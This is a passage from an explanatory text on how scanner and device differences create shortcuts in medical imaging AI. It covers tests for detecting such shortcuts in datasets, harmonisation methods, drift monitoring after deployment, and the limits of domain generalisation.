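In *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026) applied ComBat to 2,108 brain MRI scans from a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The 818 participants came from 58 sites with one scanner each. After allowing for diagnosis, age, sex and a genetic risk factor, the average thickness of the brain's cortex still differed significantly between scanners at 92% of the points measured. ComBat reduced this to less than 0.5%. Their own version, Tensor-ComBat, which accounts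 for each point's location in the brain, did as well on this measure and produced fewer extreme values.

The data suited harmonisation because 52 of the 58 sites had people with Alzheimer's and 55 had healthy participants. At most sites, the method could therefore compare participants with people elsewhere who had the same diagnosis. Harmonisation can do serious damage when diagnosis is more closely tied to the scanner.

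Suppose the cortex is 2.5 millimetres thick in healthy people and 2.3 in sick people, and scanner B adds 0.1 to every measurement while scanner A adds nothing. Each scanner measures the same number of people. On scanner A, 90% of them are healthy, so the average is 2.48. On scanner B, 90% are sick, so the average is 2.42. A researcher who ignores the diagnosis would conclude that scanner B reads 0.06 too low and add 0.06 to its measurements. This moves them in the wrong direction, so scanner B now reads 0.16 too high. In the combined data, the average difference between healthy and sick people is now about 0.07, although the true difference is 0.2.

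Including the diagnosis solves this problem, because the researcher then compares sick people with sick people and finds the true shift of 0.1. But this works only if both scanners measured some people with each diagnosis. If scanner A had measured only healthy people and scanner B only sick ones, the averages would be 2.5 and 2.4. The researcher couldn't tell whether the disease thins the cortex by 0.2 and scanner B adds 0.1, or the disease thins it by 0.1 and scanner B adds nothing. Measuring a few healthy people on scanner B would settle the question, but measuring more healthy people on scanner A or more sick people on scanner B would not.

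Including the diagnosis also creates a problem when the model is in use, because a new patient's diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict. Researchers can estimate each scanner's shift in advance from scans of patients with known diagnoses and apply that estimate to new patients, but a new scanner has no such scans yet.

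## Testing a dataset before training and watching for changes in use

Researchers who receive a finished dataset cannot change which patients went to which machine, but they can test whether the instrument predicts the label. The first four tests in this table need no model for the task itself, while the last two need at least a quickly trained trial model.

| Test | What it needs | What it measures |
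|---|---|---|
| Count the labels for each instrument | Labels and device records | Whether every instrument has the same share of positives |
| Predict the label from the records alone | Labels and all records of the measurement | Whether several records together predict the label |
| Predict the label from irrelevant parts of the image | Images and labels | Whether the images contain clues besides the disease |
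| Predict the instrument from the image | Images and device records | Whether a model could recognise the instrument |
| Compare the AUC overall and within each device | Scores from a trial model | Whether the ranking depends on differences between devices |
| Hold out one device | Several trial models | How much performance falls on an unfamiliar device |

### Counting labels for each instrument

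The quickest test is to make a table with one row for each combination of instrument and software version, and one column for each label. The dataset passes if the share of positives is about the same in every row, though some variation is normal. If 20% of all cases are positive and each machine has 200 cases, the share will fall outside the range of 14.5% to 25.5% for about one machine in 20 by chance.

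If the shares differ by more than this, a model can gain accuracy by recognising the machine. But even a perfectly balanced table can mislead, because the records may omit something that matters, such as a compression setting or a repair. A clue can also be split between two variables, as in the earlier example of the machine and the age group.

### Predicting the label from the records alone

To search for such combinations, researchers can train a simple classifier to predict the label without images, using only records such as the device, software version, settings, department and date. The dataset passes if the classifier's AUC on new cases is near 0.5. The hip fracture data that Badgeley and colleagues studied would fail this test badly.

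A high AUC does not always mean that the dataset is flawed. Age predicts many diseases for good medical reasons, so researchers should test facts about the patient separately from records of how the measurement was made. The patient's department is harder to judge, because it does provide real medical information. Doctors send people to the emergency department because they seem ill, but a model that relies on the department will still fail if the hospital reorganises its departments.

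This test also cannot show whether a model uses the evidence it should. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) demonstrates this with text benchmarks, in which a model judges or answers something from a supplied passage. In an artificial version of the HotpotQA benchmark, the metadata predicted the outputs only moderately well (a score of 0.643), yet swapping the passages between questions had no effect on the outputs. Shao therefore recommends reporting a swap test alongside the metadata test. With medical images, researchers could swap images between patients whose records match and see whether the trial model's accuracy falls.

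### Predicting the label from parts that should not matter

In this test, researchers cover the part of each image that could show the disease and train a classifier on the rest. With sensor data, they can train it on the seconds before the sample arrives. Those seconds were enough to identify the gas in the recordings that Dennler and colleagues examined.

If a classifier does well when the relevant part of each image is covered, that is a bad sign for the dataset, but the clue it uses may not come from the instrument. The border of a chest X-ray can show a cable or the position of the patient's arms, and both may depend on how ill the patient is. A cover that follows the outline of each tumour also reveals its size and shape, so researchers should cover the same area in every image.

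If the classifier does no better than chance, the visible area probably contains no strong clues. The covered area may still contain some, because noise and sharpening affect the lungs as well as the border.

When the test finds a clue, researchers can map which image regions influence a model's predictions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that a practical method should analyse whole datasets, produce numbers as well as pictures, and not require anyone to mark suspicious regions in advance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) proposes checking candidate attributes, such as site and scanner, one at a time. Its method maps influence on a grid, which works best when images are roughly aligned, because otherwise a square that covers the lung in one image may cover the shoulder in the next.

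### Predicting the instrument from the image

A classifier trained to identify which instrument produced each example will often succeed, as one did almost perfectly on the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. Researchers should train separate classifiers on positive and negative cases, because if most patients on one machine are sick, a classifier trained on everyone could identify the machine from signs of the disease.

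If the classifier can't identify the device, that is reassuring, but a larger network might still find a trace it missed. If it can, the researchers don't need to reject the dataset. A recognisable device creates a harmful shortcut only if the model uses it, and training rewards a model for using it only if the device helps to predict the label.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, combined these two conditions in a method called G-AUDIT. The team included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They measure how well an attribute *A* predicts the label *Y* by its *utility*:

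utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. After scaling, 0 means no association and 1 means the attribute determines the label. In the worked example, where the machine matches the label in 90% of cases, the machine's utility is 0.53. The second measure, *detectability*, similarly describes how well a network can predict the attribute from the image.

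The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task is to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
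| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image dimensions are the most likely shortcuts because they score highest on both measures. They have nothing to do with cancer but can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The network could recover the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect, but it did not predict the label in this dataset, so a model would gain nothing from using it.

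With two machines and two equally common labels, even a utility of 0.05 would mean that the machine matched the label in about 63% of cases. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained models on them, and then reversed the link between the mark and the label in the test images. When the mark had about the same utility as the year or the dimensions, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was easy to see and real associations rarely reverse completely. But the method scores each attribute separately, so several weak clues together could do more harm than any one score suggests.

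The researchers also tested 34,386 intensive care records from MIMIC-III, the Boston database described earlier. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a temperature that nobody had recorded. A new record system can change which values are missing even if the patients stay the same.

### Changing the trace to see whether the model reacts

The most direct way to test whether a trained model uses a trace is to change only the trace. Paired recordings do this with real instruments, and software can simulate the change.

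Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, used software to recolour images of bowel cancer slides from 738 patients. The software estimated how strongly each of the two standard dyes had coloured a slide, then recalculated the image for four other staining conditions taken from real slides. The researchers tested 306 models that predict a genetic feature of the tumour. The gap between a model's best and worst AUC across staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

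The patients and tissue were the same each time, so the simulated stain caused these gaps. A model's AUC on the original slides correlated only weakly with the size of its gap (−0.28), so an ordinary test would have been a poor way to choose a robust model. AUC stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, so researchers should also count how many decisions change at the model's threshold.

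A model can react to a change in appearance without having learned a shortcut, since an offset can also move its scores. But *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) provides evidence that associations in the training data make models more sensitive to such changes. Networks trained on photographs became more sensitive to image processing and camera settings as the link between JPEG compression and the label grew stronger. This also happened for settings other than compression.

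### Comparing the AUC overall and within each device

For this test, researchers calculate the AUC for all test cases together and then for each device separately. The model passes if the overall AUC is similar to the separate ones. If the overall AUC is clearly higher, the model may be relying on which device was used, though this is not proof, for the reasons given in the worked example.

An offset has the opposite effect and can hide a shortcut. Suppose two machines see equal shares of sick patients, and one of them adds 1 to every *x* in the worked example. The plain model's AUC is still 0.921 within each machine but only 0.896 overall, because healthy patients on one machine now outrank some sick patients on the other. If a model has both faults, their effects can cancel out, leaving the overall and within-machine AUCs similar. Researchers should therefore also compare the average scores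 of healthy patients on each device.

The separate figures are useful because a good overall result can hide poor performance on one device. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with AI for surgical video, where averaging a model's accuracy over a whole operation can hide poor results in the most important phases.

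### Holding out a device

In a *held-out-device test*, researchers train a model without data from one instrument, test it on that instrument, and repeat the process for each of the others. For a fair comparison, they should train a second model on the same number of cases, including some from the held-out device, and test both models on the same new patients. Otherwise, lower accuracy could just mean that the device's patients are harder to diagnose.

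The prostate MRI network that Guo and colleagues trained only on Siemens images clearly failed this kind of comparison. Such a failure shows that the model transfers poorly, but not why. The researchers should also report sensitivity and recall rate at the original threshold, because AUC can be high even when the threshold is badly placed, as happened in Aberdeen.

Passing a test on a held-out device is evidence about similar devices. Two scanners from one manufacturer may share image processing, so it is better to also run a test with all of a manufacturer's devices held out. A shortcut can also work on the held-out device, as DeGrave and colleagues found with the position of patients in COVID-19 X-rays. A dataset from three devices allows only three such single-device tests, however many patients it contains, so they give little evidence of how much the results would vary across future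 devices.

### Why a change can go unnoticed

A clinic may start using a new instrument after a model has passed every test. If the model's accuracy then drops, the clinic may not notice for months or years, because true labels can take that long to arrive. Rerunning the model on its original test set in the meantime will give the original accuracy, because the old instrument made those images.

A shortcut can also prevent software from detecting a change it was designed to detect. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, point out that a model's error rate will hardly change while its shortcut still works, even if the features it should be using have changed.

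In the worked example, suppose the machine matches the label in 99% of cases, and every machine becomes twice as noisy but keeps its usual patients and trace. The plain model's accuracy falls from 84% to 69%, but the shortcut model's falls only from 99% to 94%, because it hardly used the lungs. An alarm set to respond to a ten-point loss would miss the change if it monitored the shortcut model.

Lalletti and Teso tested the idea on a stream of 40,000 artificial objects with different sizes, colours and shapes. The rule that determined the labels changed three times. They added a spurious correlation by giving the label 1 to every object that was green or square, and used a detector that looks for changes in which features a model relies on. For two of the three types of model, the detector found only one of the changes, and for one of those two it found the change late.

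This is weak evidence about real detectors, because altering the labels also made the changes smaller. In the original data, a switch from "small and red" to "green or square" changes the correct label for 16 of the 27 possible objects. With the added correlation, the same switch changes the label for only two. The researchers call their experiments preliminary, and none used images from real instruments.

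### Reading the scanner's state from the pixels

The Aberdeen case could be solved because the file header recorded the software version. In a June 2026 preprint, *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman examined what happens when a header field does not record the relevant change.

The study used a neural network that finds and measures nodules, small growths in the lung that may be cancer. The study first compared pairs of CT images reconstructed from the same scan, one with a smooth filter and one with a sharp one. Across 155 nodules, switching filters changed the measured diameter by an average of 0.27 millimetres and moved eight nodules (5.2%) across the 6 or 8 millimetre limits that doctors use to decide on follow-up. In a larger group of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 millimetres crossed a limit, but none of those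 above 10 did. The network's confidence that it had found a nodule did not change significantly.

Soliman then altered one property at a time in about 180 other cases. Added noise lowered the network's confidence, especially for nodules under 6 millimetres, but did not affect their measured size. Changing the filter affected the measured size but not the confidence. A hospital that monitors only how many nodules the network finds could therefore miss a change that affects patients' follow-up. The simulation is a poor guide to how large these effects are, though, because its filter change altered measured diameters by about 1 millimetre, far more than the real filter change did.

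The study calculated four numbers from patches of each image to recognise the filter without using the header. They describe the noise, the sharpness of edges, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. These numbers distinguished the two filters in patients with an AUC of about 0.95. In scans of a *phantom*, an object made for testing scanners, they distinguished two reconstruction methods with an AUC of 0.995. The header field for the filter was "STANDARD" for both methods, so they could not be distinguished by that field.

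This is good evidence that pixels can reveal a change that one header field misses. The study compared the pixels with only that field, so it does not show that the whole header is uninformative. Other fields might record the reconstruction method.

The study also used 737 nodules to test whether the filter had a similar effect across GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. A classifier trained on images from three manufacturers' scanners distinguished smooth from sharp images from the fourth with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98, about as well as one trained on the fourth manufacturer's images. But this classifier used the nodule network's internal embeddings. A hospital monitoring a commercial model whose embeddings it cannot see would need the four pixel measurements instead, and Soliman has not yet shown that these transfer between manufacturers in the same way.

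### Dating the changes in knee scans

Older research on knee MRI shows how hospitals can reconstruct a scanner's history, and why knowing when the scanner changed may not be enough to correct the data. *Simple Methods for Scanner Drift Normalization* (Dam, 2017) studied software that measures the volume of cartilage, which people with arthritis slowly lose. They often lose less than 1% a year, so a small change in the scanner can hide the loss.

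In the study, Dam distinguishes *drift*, a gradual loss of signal as equipment wears, from *shift*, an abrupt change after a repair or update. For one group of patients, he took the dates of possible shifts from the scanner's maintenance log. For another, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, he used the station name and software version in the file headers. He added two possible dates where a plot of average brightness visibly jumped.

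The first correction used these dates to fit a straight line to the average brightness between one shift and the next. It then estimated how brightness affected the measured volume and adjusted the volumes accordingly. The second correction, which did not use the dates, aligned each scan with a set of reference scans and rescaled its brightness to match them before the software measured the cartilage.

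| Measurement of 565 knees | Average change in cartilage over a year |
|---|---|
| Human experts | −1.2% |
| Software, no correction | +1.0% |
| Software, correction based on dates | +0.8% |
| Software, correction based on images | −0.9% |

Without correction, the software showed cartilage growing in patients who were losing it. The correction based on dates hardly helped. Dam suggests that average brightness also depended on the patient's build, and that the relationship between brightness and volume was not linear. Aligning the scans beforehand reduced the influence of build.

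The image-based correction did not help in a smaller group of 44 knees, where the software still overestimated the change. The reference measurements in that group were partly automatic, so scanner drift may have affected them too. Maintenance logs therefore help in deciding when to look for a change, but someone still has to measure its effect on the images and the model.

### What guidance asks hospitals to do

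In May 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved guidance on imaging AI that it had written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. According to the ACR (2026) summary, practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before use, monitor it for drift, and define rules for stopping it.

The text that ACR put to its council says the local test should use images from a range of manufacturers, models and protocols, and that the practice should decide in advance what performance it will accept. Medical physicists should help assess how changes in hardware or protocols affect the AI, and practices should decide who has the authority to take a tool offline. The text suggests specific stopping rules only for problems with children's scans, and lets each practice set the acceptable limits. It describes itself as educational and does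 not set a legal standard.

According to the same text, the FDA requires manufacturers to supply instructions describing how a tool performed before clearance. It has also asked for comments on how to measure AI performance in real use. In its reply, ACR warned that scanners and protocols will keep changing and said some institutions test a new tool in three phases over about three to six months.

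To help practices monitor AI tools, the ACR runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares a tool's outputs with findings that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. These findings are available much sooner than a final diagnosis. But the reports can be wrong, and seeing the AI's answer may influence the radiologist. Soliman adds that such comparisons can show that performance has changed, but not whether the scanner or the patients caused the change. To find the cause, a hospital also needs to monitor the images.

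### A routine for each device

A practical routine starts with a fixed reference set that staff measure again after every service or update. A pathology laboratory can keep 50 slides and rescan them. The set should include some slides whose scores are close to the threshold, because their classifications will change first. Scanning the set twice before the update shows how much the scores vary even when the scanner has not changed.

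For X-rays and CT scans, hospitals can use stored raw data, as described earlier, or scan a phantom. A phantom scan shows changes in noise and sharpness but not how the model will respond to patients. Dam notes that phantoms are harder to make for MRI because they may need to imitate several tissues for each type of scan.

Rerunning the model on stored images can reveal a change in the model or in the software that prepares its inputs, but not a change in the scanner.

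The second part of the routine is a log of how many patients the model flags on each device. Suppose a machine takes 300 screens a month, about as many as each machine in Aberdeen, and the model normally flags 10% of them. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 1.7 percentage points

An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound below 4.8% or above 15.2%. It would detect a jump to 30% in the first month. A rise to 12% would usually stay within the limits, so the hospital would need to combine about 2,000 screens, or nearly seven months of data, for an even chance of detecting it. With 20 devices, chance alone would set off an alarm about every 18 months.

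The flag rate can also stay the same while the model gets worse. When the noise doubled in the worked example, the plain model still flagged exactly half of all patients, but the spread of its scores increased by more than 50%. The log should therefore include the spread of the scores and simple measurements of each image, such as noise and sharpness.

Finally, the hospital needs to write a rule for suspending the model before anything goes wrong. The rule should state which results trigger a suspension, who makes the decision, how staff will work without the model, and what evidence they need before using it again. It can allow suspension for a single device, so that a fault on one scanner does not stop the model everywhere.

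*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) gives an example in which a scanner received a software update in week 6, and in week 7 the distribution of the model's predictions moved past a preset limit. In week 8, staff paused the model and corrected errors in how other software prepared the images. They retested the model before using it again, and its predictions were back to normal by week 10. A hospital in this position should also review the patients scanned between the update and the pause, because their results may have been wrong.

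## How far the data-generating process can be examined

Most of the tests in the previous section compare groups of cases, such as sick and healthy patients scanned on the same machine. Researchers can't make that comparison if one of the groups is missing from the data, if nobody recorded which machine was used, or if the machine they need to test has not been built yet.

### When each diagnosis has its own machine

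Suppose that in a set of 1,000 X-rays, machine A took all the images of sick patients and machine B took all the images of healthy patients. The lungs look brighter in the sick patients' images.

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 500 patients, average brightness 60 | No patients |
| Machine B | No patients | 500 patients, average brightness 50 |

The difference of 10 is the effect of the disease plus the effect of the machine. The data give only this total, so many explanations fit equally well:

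| Disease adds | Machine A adds | Sick on A | Healthy on B | Healthy on A | Sick on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 14 | −4 | 60 | 50 | 46 | 64 |

These explanations disagree only about the two groups that have no patients, so collecting more patients in the same way would not show which is right. Likewise, a neural network that recognises the disease and one that recognises the machine would both be right about every image, including the held-out test images. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this extreme case, where some combinations are absent, a perfect spurious correlation.

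As in the earlier example of cortex thickness, scanning a few healthy people on the sick patients' machine would settle the question if that machine brightens everyone's lungs equally. If it might brighten diseased lungs more, the researchers would also need to scan some sick patients on the other machine. They would then have four unknowns (the baseline, the effect of the disease, the effect of the machine, and the interaction between disease and machine), so they would need averages from all four groups. A phantom scanned on both machines could also help, as long as the machines process it like a real chest.

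### Scanners and the people who live near them

In real datasets the overlap is usually partial, but it can still be too small. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its models predicted cognitive test results from the brain scans of American children aged about ten, who took part in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study at 21 sites. The models also received information such as age, household income, parental education and the scanner's serial number.

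The best models explained 22% of the variation in scores for fluid cognition (solving new problems) and 37% for crystallised cognition (accumulated knowledge). Models without the regional brain measurements explained 14% and 28%. The researchers estimated how strongly each additional fact influenced the predictions, and the scanner ranked highest. That ranking is only a rough guide, because each scanner had a separate input and the method added up the influence of all of them.

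Even a precise ranking would not explain why the scanner mattered. A scanner stays in one place, so its serial number also indicates where a participant's family lives. Rahman and colleagues say that their analysis "cannot separate technical acquisition effects from site-associated participant characteristics".

The counts in their study also suggest that selection played a part. Among children with usable structural scans, 49% of those scanned on Siemens machines also had usable scans of the other two types, compared with 37% for GE and 25% for Philips. Children with all three types averaged 94.3 on fluid cognition, compared with 92.0 for the whole structural group. Having complete data was therefore related to both scanner and score, and selecting children with complete data can create a correlation between the two even if none exists among all the children.

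Other brain research has the same problem. *Site effects how-to and when*, an overview of correction methods, notes that a site and its sample of participants are often indistinguishable. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier research in which equipment differences and recruitment differences were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

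Comparing people only within each site keeps the scanner the same. *A Wavelet-Based Framework for Mapping Long Memory in Resting-State fMRI* (2025) tried this with a public collection of scans from research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But each site had only 54 to 161 participants and a narrow age range, and the data could not reliably separate the effects of age from those of the site.

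In *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) propose matching similar people across sites and declining to estimate a scanner effect when too few matches remain. If one site scanned mostly young people and another mostly old ones, standard harmonisation still corrects the data, by extending the trend at each site to ages that the site hardly covered. In simulations where the true trend was curved, this could leave the sites as different as they were before the correction.

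The researchers applied their method to 27 brain-imaging datasets with more than 1,700 people, matching participants on age, sex and continent. Matching left fewer than 30 scans in 242 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets. In one pair, one dataset was entirely female, the other entirely male, and their ages did not overlap. In such a case, even infinite data from the same kinds of people would not reveal a scanner effect. A standard statistical test almost never found a difference between datasets with little overlap, and a reader could mistake that for evidence that the scanners gave equivalent results.

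Matching also fails if an unrecorded difference affects both the choice of site and the scan. Bridgeford and colleagues therefore recommend paired recordings where possible. People can still change between scans, for example by getting tired, so the order of the scanners should be random.

### Too many combinations to fill

Collecting every diagnosis on every type of instrument takes far more data when the instruments vary in several ways. Suppose a cancer screening programme uses machines from five vendors, each with four software versions, three settings and two dose levels. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. If 0.8% of participants have cancer, collecting 50 cancers from each combination, or 6,000 in total, would mean screening 750,000 people, more than six times as many as in the historical part of the Google study in London. Even then, an estimated sensitivity of 90% for any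 one combination would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The true number would be higher because clinics don't use all combinations equally. If only one screen in 1,000 used the rarest combination, collecting 50 cancers from that combination would take 6.25 million screens.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by making assumptions or by using each patient more than once:

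| Design | Groups with 50 cancers | People screened |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 120 | 750,000 |
| Same raw data processed with all four software versions | 30 | 187,500 |
| Every pair of vendor and software version | 20 | 125,000 |
| Every vendor, with the other factors spread evenly | 5 | 31,250 |

The last design works if each factor has a separate effect. For example, changing the dose must shift the scores by the same amount on every vendor's machine. This assumption is hard to believe for software, because version 2 from one vendor has nothing to do with version 2 from another. The third design avoids it but still treats the effects of settings and dose as separate. Processing the same raw data several times requires no such assumption, but each vendor must supply its old software.

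Archives can also supply more cancer cases without new screening. But if the cancer cases come from the archive and the healthy cases from current patients, the collectors may create the same problem as the teams that combined separate sources of COVID-19 X-rays.

Research on rare groups can't come close to these numbers. *Harmonization mitigates diffusion MRI scanner effects in infancy* (2026) used scans of 437 infants from a study with 27 recruitment sites and six scanner models. That averages about 73 infants per scanner model, and dividing them by site, software or diagnosis would make the groups even smaller.

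### Software, metadata and training data that outsiders can't see

Researchers may have enough cases but not know how a machine produced the images. Manufacturers often keep their image-processing methods secret, so a hospital may have to use the phantom scans or stored raw data described earlier to work out what an update changed. Results from a phantom may not transfer perfectly to patients, because some software adjusts its processing to the content of each image.

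Lost records are harder to replace. Ramos and colleagues had to collect their own photographs partly because most image datasets do not include camera metadata. For their processing experiments they used standard datasets whose images had already been processed in unknown ways, so their changes were added on top of earlier ones. In medical datasets, anonymisation software may remove serial numbers and dates because they could help identify a patient.

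If device records are missing, researchers can try to group the images by likely device from the pixels, but they may group them by differences between patients instead. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) tested classifiers that identify the site of a brain scan. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every site equal weight, was 0.81 to 1.00 on complete images and still 0.73 to 0.86 on head outlines alone. Predicting the site from age, sex and diagnosis reached only 0.22. So the sites differed in the visible shape of the head, and a classifier can identify a site without using the scanner's contrast or noise.

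If a foundation model's developers do not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot count how often each scanner appeared with each disease, or be sure that a test on a "new" device is really new to the model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that datasets collected from across the web may include the kinds of images that researchers use to test models on unfamiliar data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that this may be true of the training data for CLIP, which does very well on several standard tests without being trained for them.

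Outsiders can still test how such a model behaves, as the PathoROB researchers did with 20 pathology models. To make sure the test images are new, they can use a scanner that went on sale after the model's training ended, or new, unpublished recordings. This gives a fair test on that scanner, but it doesn't reveal what the developers trained the model on.

### Instruments that do not exist yet

Data collected today cannot include images from next year's scanners. Researchers in *domain generalisation* try to solve this problem by training models on data from several known sources, called domains, so that the models will work on an unknown one. Their methods usually look for patterns that stay the same in every training domain.

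*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight domain generalisation methods with plain training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time leaving out one domain for testing. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. The published version (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen methods, with the same result.

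One of the seven datasets resembles a broken shortcut. It contains coloured digits whose colour predicts the label, but how strongly it does so differs between domains. In the other six datasets, the domains differ mainly in appearance. The table compares plain training with the method that did best on average, and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain.

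| Test accuracy | Settings chosen using training domains | Settings chosen using test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, all seven datasets | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Best other method, all seven datasets | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Plain training, coloured digits | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM, coloured digits | 51.8% | 70.2% |

IRM did almost 12 points better than plain training on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test domain. Nobody has such data for a future instrument. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes something about what stays the same between domains, and that nobody can test that assumption in advance.

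A later paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, finds that many popular benchmarks contain no change in spurious correlations that would harm a model. Standard training can therefore do well on them even if the model still relies on spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Olawale Salaudeen, one of the researchers, as saying that people in the field tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use.

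A pattern called *accuracy on the line* supports this assumption. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that the pattern can come from averaging over many kinds of test images, and that it breaks down in some groups of them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse it. The pattern also reverses in the worked example, where the shortcut model beats the plain model only until the hospital replaces its machines.

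A newer benchmark suggests that domain generalization methods can help, but much less than data from the new domain. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several types of data. In one task, networks diagnosed faults in electric motors from vibration and sound, under operating conditions absent from the training data. Plain training reached 69.9% accuracy, the best domain generalization method reached 78.2%, and training on data from the test conditions reached 99.9%. The method that did best on average in most of the kitchen-video tests came last on the motors, so an engineer could not have safely chosen a method by its results on another task. The domains differed in operating conditions rather than sensors, so the size of the gap may not apply to a change of instrument.

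Some evidence also comes from medical devices. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a comparison on retinal scans from three vendors, in which networks designed for the task did slightly better than an adapted foundation model. It also describes a benchmark of 100 network variants, whose scores were hard to tell apart on familiar datasets but differed on unfamiliar ones. Testing on an unfamiliar device is therefore still useful for choosing between models, though it can't guarantee how the chosen model will perform on another device.

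One benchmark tests whether networks trained on other kinds of pictures can recognise cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in reality it would be easiest to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. Similarly, a hospital can label a small set of scans from a new scanner before it relies on the model's results. At Moorfields, outlines drawn on 152 scans were enough to fix a system that had failed on a new retinal scanner.

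### Causes nobody thought to check

Researchers can balance, record and test only the factors they think of. In Aberdeen, five machines of the same make and model turned out to differ in their software. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020) points out that researchers neither know nor have records of all the factors that could distort their data. It proposes estimating substitutes for the unknown factors, but this too depends on assumptions, and a substitute could capture real biology as well as a fault in the data.

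A weak test can miss a factor's effect even when someone checks for it. *Harmonization Benchmarking Tool for Neuroimaging Datasets* (2022) found site effects at 43% of the points tested in a set of brain scans. Simple rescaling reduced this to 27%, and ComBat reduced it to zero. The paper warns that the zero may reflect the limits of the test as much as the success of ComBat.

*Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy* shows that a correction can pass a test while leaving the site identifiable. A classifier trained on uncorrected brain images identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. On images corrected by three methods, its accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.45, which researchers would usually read as success. But new classifiers trained on the corrected images reached 0.87 to 0.91, because the corrections had changed the site's traces into a form that the old classifier could not detect.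 Checking a correction therefore requires training a new classifier on the corrected images.

Some checks can reveal a problem even when no one suspects its cause. Testing a model on a device held out of training measures the combined effect of everything that differs about that device. Each machine's monthly flag rate can jump whether the cause is software, dust or a new technician. People still have to find the cause themselves.

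Models may also be able to learn to resist spurious correlations that nobody listed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that process images and text on examples of many types of spurious correlation, then tested them on types absent from the training data. Accuracy on the new types rose as the number of types in training grew. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell, and the experiment did not involve medical instruments.

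### Whether to remove information about the instrument

Device traces can also be useful, because the choice of machine can carry clinical information. For example, staff may order a portable X-ray because a patient is too unstable to move. In the worked example, ignoring the machine lowers a model's accuracy by almost nine points for as long as the hospital's practice stays the same. Bell and Wang argue that whether a correlation is desirable is a judgement that depends on the situation, not a fixed statistical property.

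There are two separate reasons to tell a model which instrument was used. The first is to correct the measurements. In the earlier example where one of two machines adds 1 to every *x*, a model that is given the machine's identity can subtract the 1 and raise its overall AUC from 0.896 to 0.921, without using any information about who was measured on which machine.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) supports giving a model such information. Models that received a description of the style usually did better on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches than models trained on the pooled images alone, although the gain was marginal for the largest models. A scanner's serial number is a poor description, because a model can't have learned anything about a serial number that wasn't in its training data. The dose, filter and pixel size are more likely to be useful, since a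 new scanner may have values similar to those of an old one.

The second reason is to use the fact that sicker patients go to certain machines. This is riskier, but it doesn't have to depend on hidden traces. In the worked example's best score, 2x + 2.197D, the term 2.197D reflects only how common the disease is among each machine's patients. Engineers could train the image model on balanced data so that it supplies only 2x, then add the second term using the hospital's records of disease rates in each department.

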